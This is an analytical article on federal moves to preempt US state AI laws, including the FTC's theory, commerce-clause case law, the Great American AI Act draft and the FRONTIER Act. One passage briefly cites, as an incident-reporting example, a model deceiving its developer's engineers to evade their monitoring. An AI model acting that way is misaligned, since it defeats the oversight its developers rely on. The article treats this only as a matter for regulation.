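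| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement | Explain how the agency reads its ban on deceptive practices | A policy statement does not bind courts or states |
| Recommendations for legislation | Propose a national law | Congress has to pass it |

The funding condition applies to "non-deployment" funds, roughly the money left over after a state has paid to build its broadband networks. When Congress used highway money to get states to raise the drinking age, it wrote the condition into a statute. The Supreme Court upheld that condition in 1987, partly because a state that refused would lose only a small share of its highway funds. The 2021 law that created the broadband program does not mention state AI laws, so a state could argue that the Commerce Department added the condition after the state had joined. The state might win, but it would have to wait for a court to release the money.

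The FTC's theory is more unusual and relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under this theory, a state that makes a developer change a model's accurate output to avoid unequal results between groups forces the developer to deceive its users, so the developer cannot obey both laws. The commission voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's 2024 act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

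EPIC, the privacy group, answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. That claim is slightly too broad, because a binding federal regulation can override a state law that conflicts with it. But a policy statement is not a binding regulation, and a conflict is hard to find here. Colorado's act required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, and a company that openly explained how it had adjusted its scores would not be deceiving anyone.

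The Justice Department has mostly supported lawsuits brought by others. It joined xAI's case against Colorado in April, and the legislature rewrote the law before any ruling. In August it backed a second xAI suit, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives its view without joining the case. The December order's child-safety exception did not prevent this, because it limits only the legislation that the order asked White House advisers to draft.

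By the end of November neither the litigation task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling. That month the Justice Department also created a separate task force to coordinate federal criminal and civil cases against people who misuse AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Many of the states also aim to curb such misuse.

### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce?

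The December order listed interstate commerce first among the grounds on which the task force could sue. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, has also argued that some state AI laws violate the commerce clause. The argument is that a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a state rule on how to train, test or document the model in effect governs users in all fifty states.

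Proponents then draw on two lines of Supreme Court decisions. In one, the court struck down state laws that controlled prices or transactions in other states. In the other, it weighed a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Proponents argue that many differing AI laws impose a heavy burden, especially on startups, while the benefit to any one state's residents is speculative.

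*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which let California keep its pork law, tested both lines. The voter-approved law bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the nation's pork, and farmers in other states said that compliance would raise their costs by 9.2 percent. They conceded that the law did not favor Californian farmers.

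All nine justices refused to hold that a state law is automatically invalid because it controls conduct elsewhere. They reasoned that the older decisions had struck down laws that protected local businesses from outside competition, and that many ordinary state laws affect people in other states. The justices ruled 5 to 4 that the farmers could not go on to argue that the burden exceeded the benefit. Four of the five in the majority thought the farmers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Three, including two of those four, thought judges have no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections. But six justices accepted that courts can still weigh burdens against benefits in other cases.

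The ruling defeats the simplest argument against the frontier AI laws, that they affect conduct in other states. California's SB 53 affects how a Texas developer documents its model, but the pork law affected how Iowa farmers built their barns, and that was not enough to invalidate it. Challengers could still argue that the burden on interstate commerce outweighs the local benefits, but that argument is weak here. Publishing a safety framework costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little, and protecting residents from a disaster is a more traditional aim for a state than improving the welfare of pigs in Iowa. A court might also ask what would happen if every state passed a law like SB 53. Developers would mostly have to write one framework and file many incident reports.

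Some state AI rules would be easier to challenge in court. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest for other states, but a developer told to train its model differently might need a second training run. Rules that contradict another state's are even more vulnerable. In 1959 the court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. That precedent would matter only if state AI laws diverged much further, because none of the three frontier laws requires what another forbids. The pork decision also left room to challenge a state law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to that state. A rule on a model that a company uses only internally, in another state, comes closest to that.

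Congress can override state laws by statute. In 2012 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a different California law, which banned the sale of pork from pigs that could not walk. A federal meat inspection law expressly barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the court found that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." California won in 2023 because no federal statute covered the size of pig pens.

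### The Great American AI Act

On March 20, 2026, the White House published legislative recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard." It wanted Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but to let them keep general laws, protections for children and rules on their own use of AI. It also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. EPIC said the plan offered little protection. The following week, Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz announced a bill to cancel the December order and its funding threat (Office of Sen. Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*).

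Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan joined because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. The draft, called the Great American AI Act, also covered schools, workforce data, cybersecurity and research, but only its frontier section would replace state law.

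Bullock finds that some of the draft's transparency provisions come almost verbatim from SB 53. The draft used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, the same $500 million revenue line for large developers, and California's deadlines of 15 days for reporting most incidents and 24 hours for the most urgent. It also required audits, as the Illinois bill did. Federally licensed auditors would have examined large developers every six months and judged whether their safety measures were adequate, while an Illinois auditor has to check only whether the company followed the act and its own framework.

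The draft was not an exact copy. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it left out registration with the government and protected whistleblowers less than California and Illinois do. It also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. In the earlier example, all three state laws required a report when a model deceived its developer's engineers to get around their monitoring. The draft did not count such deception as an incident, so if it had passed, it would have ended the three state reporting duties without creating a federal one for this case.

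Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A report ten days late might therefore lead to a $10 million penalty, ten times the maximum for a first violation in any of the three states. However, the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalties could be milder overall, because the state laws do not clearly stop a state from finding several violations in one day.

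### What the three-year preemption would have covered

The draft would have barred states and cities for three years from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. It defined development as a developer's work before deployment, including choosing training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would have kept laws of general application, the common law (which governs most injury lawsuits), and laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

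Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as "federalized," though Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The office also listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content.

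Some commentators thought the clause would override little beyond the frontier laws, but Bullock doubts courts would read it so narrowly. "Specifically regulating" is a new phrase in preemption law, and in cases about similar clauses, such as the 2012 pork case, judges looked at what a state law does in practice rather than what it claims to regulate. On that approach, he expects the clause to override parts of Texas's AI act, California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's 2026 replacement. The outcome for Colorado seems less certain than he suggests. The act's requirements for notices and human reviews concern how an employer uses software, which the draft left to the states, so a court might override only the duties on developers.

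Suppose a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm. If a company can comply with a filter that checks each message before the user sees it, the law regulates a finished product and probably survives preemption. If the company would have to retrain the model, a court might treat the law as a rule on development. The answer could differ between two companies, or change as filters improve. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where development ends and deployment begins.

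Safety and consumer groups objected at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk but thought the federal protections did not justify what states would lose. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected that oversight would pass to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to regulate AI. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

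### The FRONTIER Act and the November elections

The sponsors never introduced the draft in its original form. After seven weeks of comments, they turned its frontier provisions into a separate bill with narrower preemption, Capitol Releases reports. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

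The new bill dropped the $500 million revenue threshold. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in such spending would have to meet the main federal duties but not California's. The bill also restored registration and the requirement to report deception by a model as an incident. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state law gives a regulator.

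| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI, for ten years and later five | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The same, plus emergency orders |
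| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only those less protective than the federal bill | The same bill, as a minimum |

The wording of the FRONTIER Act leaves unclear whether it would override existing state laws. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations," which could mean that existing laws stay in force and states cannot add to them. But the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the clause as aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The summary also does not mention a three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still opposed the preemption and criticized the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

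House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, the bill expires and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They will do so in a different Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trahan had already called on November 19 for "floor preemption," under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one.

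This makes the bill easier for Democrats to support and removes much of its appeal to companies that want a single rule. Trump can still veto it, and in September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as opposed to regulation. A broad ban on state AI laws has therefore become much less likely, at least until the 2028 elections. A federal minimum is more plausible, but it needs Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

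A federal minimum would create disputes over which law is more protective, and companies and states would probably end up in court. A 72-hour reporting deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but audit requirements are harder to compare. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both require annual audits, though the Illinois requirement depends on a developer's revenue and the federal one mainly on its AI spending. The federal bill also adds continuing checks on whether the very largest developers' precautions are good enough.

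### A national rule or state experiments

Obernolte and Trahan cited the need for greater uniformity as one reason for their draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The cost of selling nationally under different state rules is a weak reason to replace the frontier laws but a stronger reason to replace laws on automated decisions, which apply to small employers. But the Obernolte-Trahan bills deal mainly with frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act expressly lets states keep making rules for companies that use AI.

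Bullock makes a better argument for federal rules, which is that states lack the capacity to enforce good ones. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors and sets only vague requirements for audits, so auditors may compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, revoke the licenses of lax ones and set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Bullock says California's law cannot improve frameworks like xAI's, which he calls barebones.

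He also argues that the federal government will act whether or not Congress does. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The department used powers that Congress had not designed for AI and gave Anthropic no hearing. A statute that set out a procedure would be safer and fairer to companies.

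Supporters of state authority reply that the federal draft shows why state experiments are useful. If the ten-year moratorium had become law in July 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, and Illinois would have had little reason to add audits. Congress would have had much less to copy. But the experiments have barely begun. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so if Congress passed a law next year, it would be copying the states' text without knowing how well it works.

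In 2025 there was an obvious risk of losing state rules and getting nothing in return. The risk is less obvious when a bill contains federal rules but leaves them to an agency that may not enforce them. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Both Obernolte-Trahan proposals reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties too, so enforcement would not depend on the department alone. State officials have themselves asked for federal rules. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to adopt a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

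### What preemption does to convergence

A federal law that copies the states' template would complete the convergence that California, New York and Illinois began. It would matter most in the other 47 states, whose residents now benefit from the template only because companies choose to apply it nationwide. It could also make the 10^26 threshold easier to update, because the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise it for every state at once.

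The same law could make the template hard to update. Congress has passed far fewer AI laws than the states have, and Bullock worries that a framework adequate for 2026 would stay in place after more capable models had made it inadequate. A three-year limit offers only limited protection, because Congress can extend it. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016 because companies and customers had become used to it. If states could not add duties during the three years, Congress would also have no new state duties to copy when the limit ran out.

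Preempting state AI laws without creating federal duties would remove the template those laws provide. Companies would probably keep their safety frameworks for a while, since several published them before any law required it and Europe still expects them. But they could weaken the frameworks or stop following them without facing a penalty from any American government.

The threat of preemption may change state laws even if Congress never acts. The clearest example is Utah, where a Republican legislator proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate leaders that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which did not pass. The White House could not have overridden the bill, but Republican leaders had political reasons to avoid a conflict with the administration. This pressure may help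 explain why only Democratic-led states have adopted frontier laws, although Republicans proposed few such bills.

The other evidence is mixed. Babwah Brennen's midyear count of state AI laws may have fallen for other reasons, such as legislative sessions that had not finished. Colorado replaced its act weeks after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit against it, but the governor had wanted changes for two years. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the December order, and Illinois enacted the strictest frontier law about a month after the draft bill to override it appeared. Neither state gave up its law, though both laws include terms for accepting federal rules.
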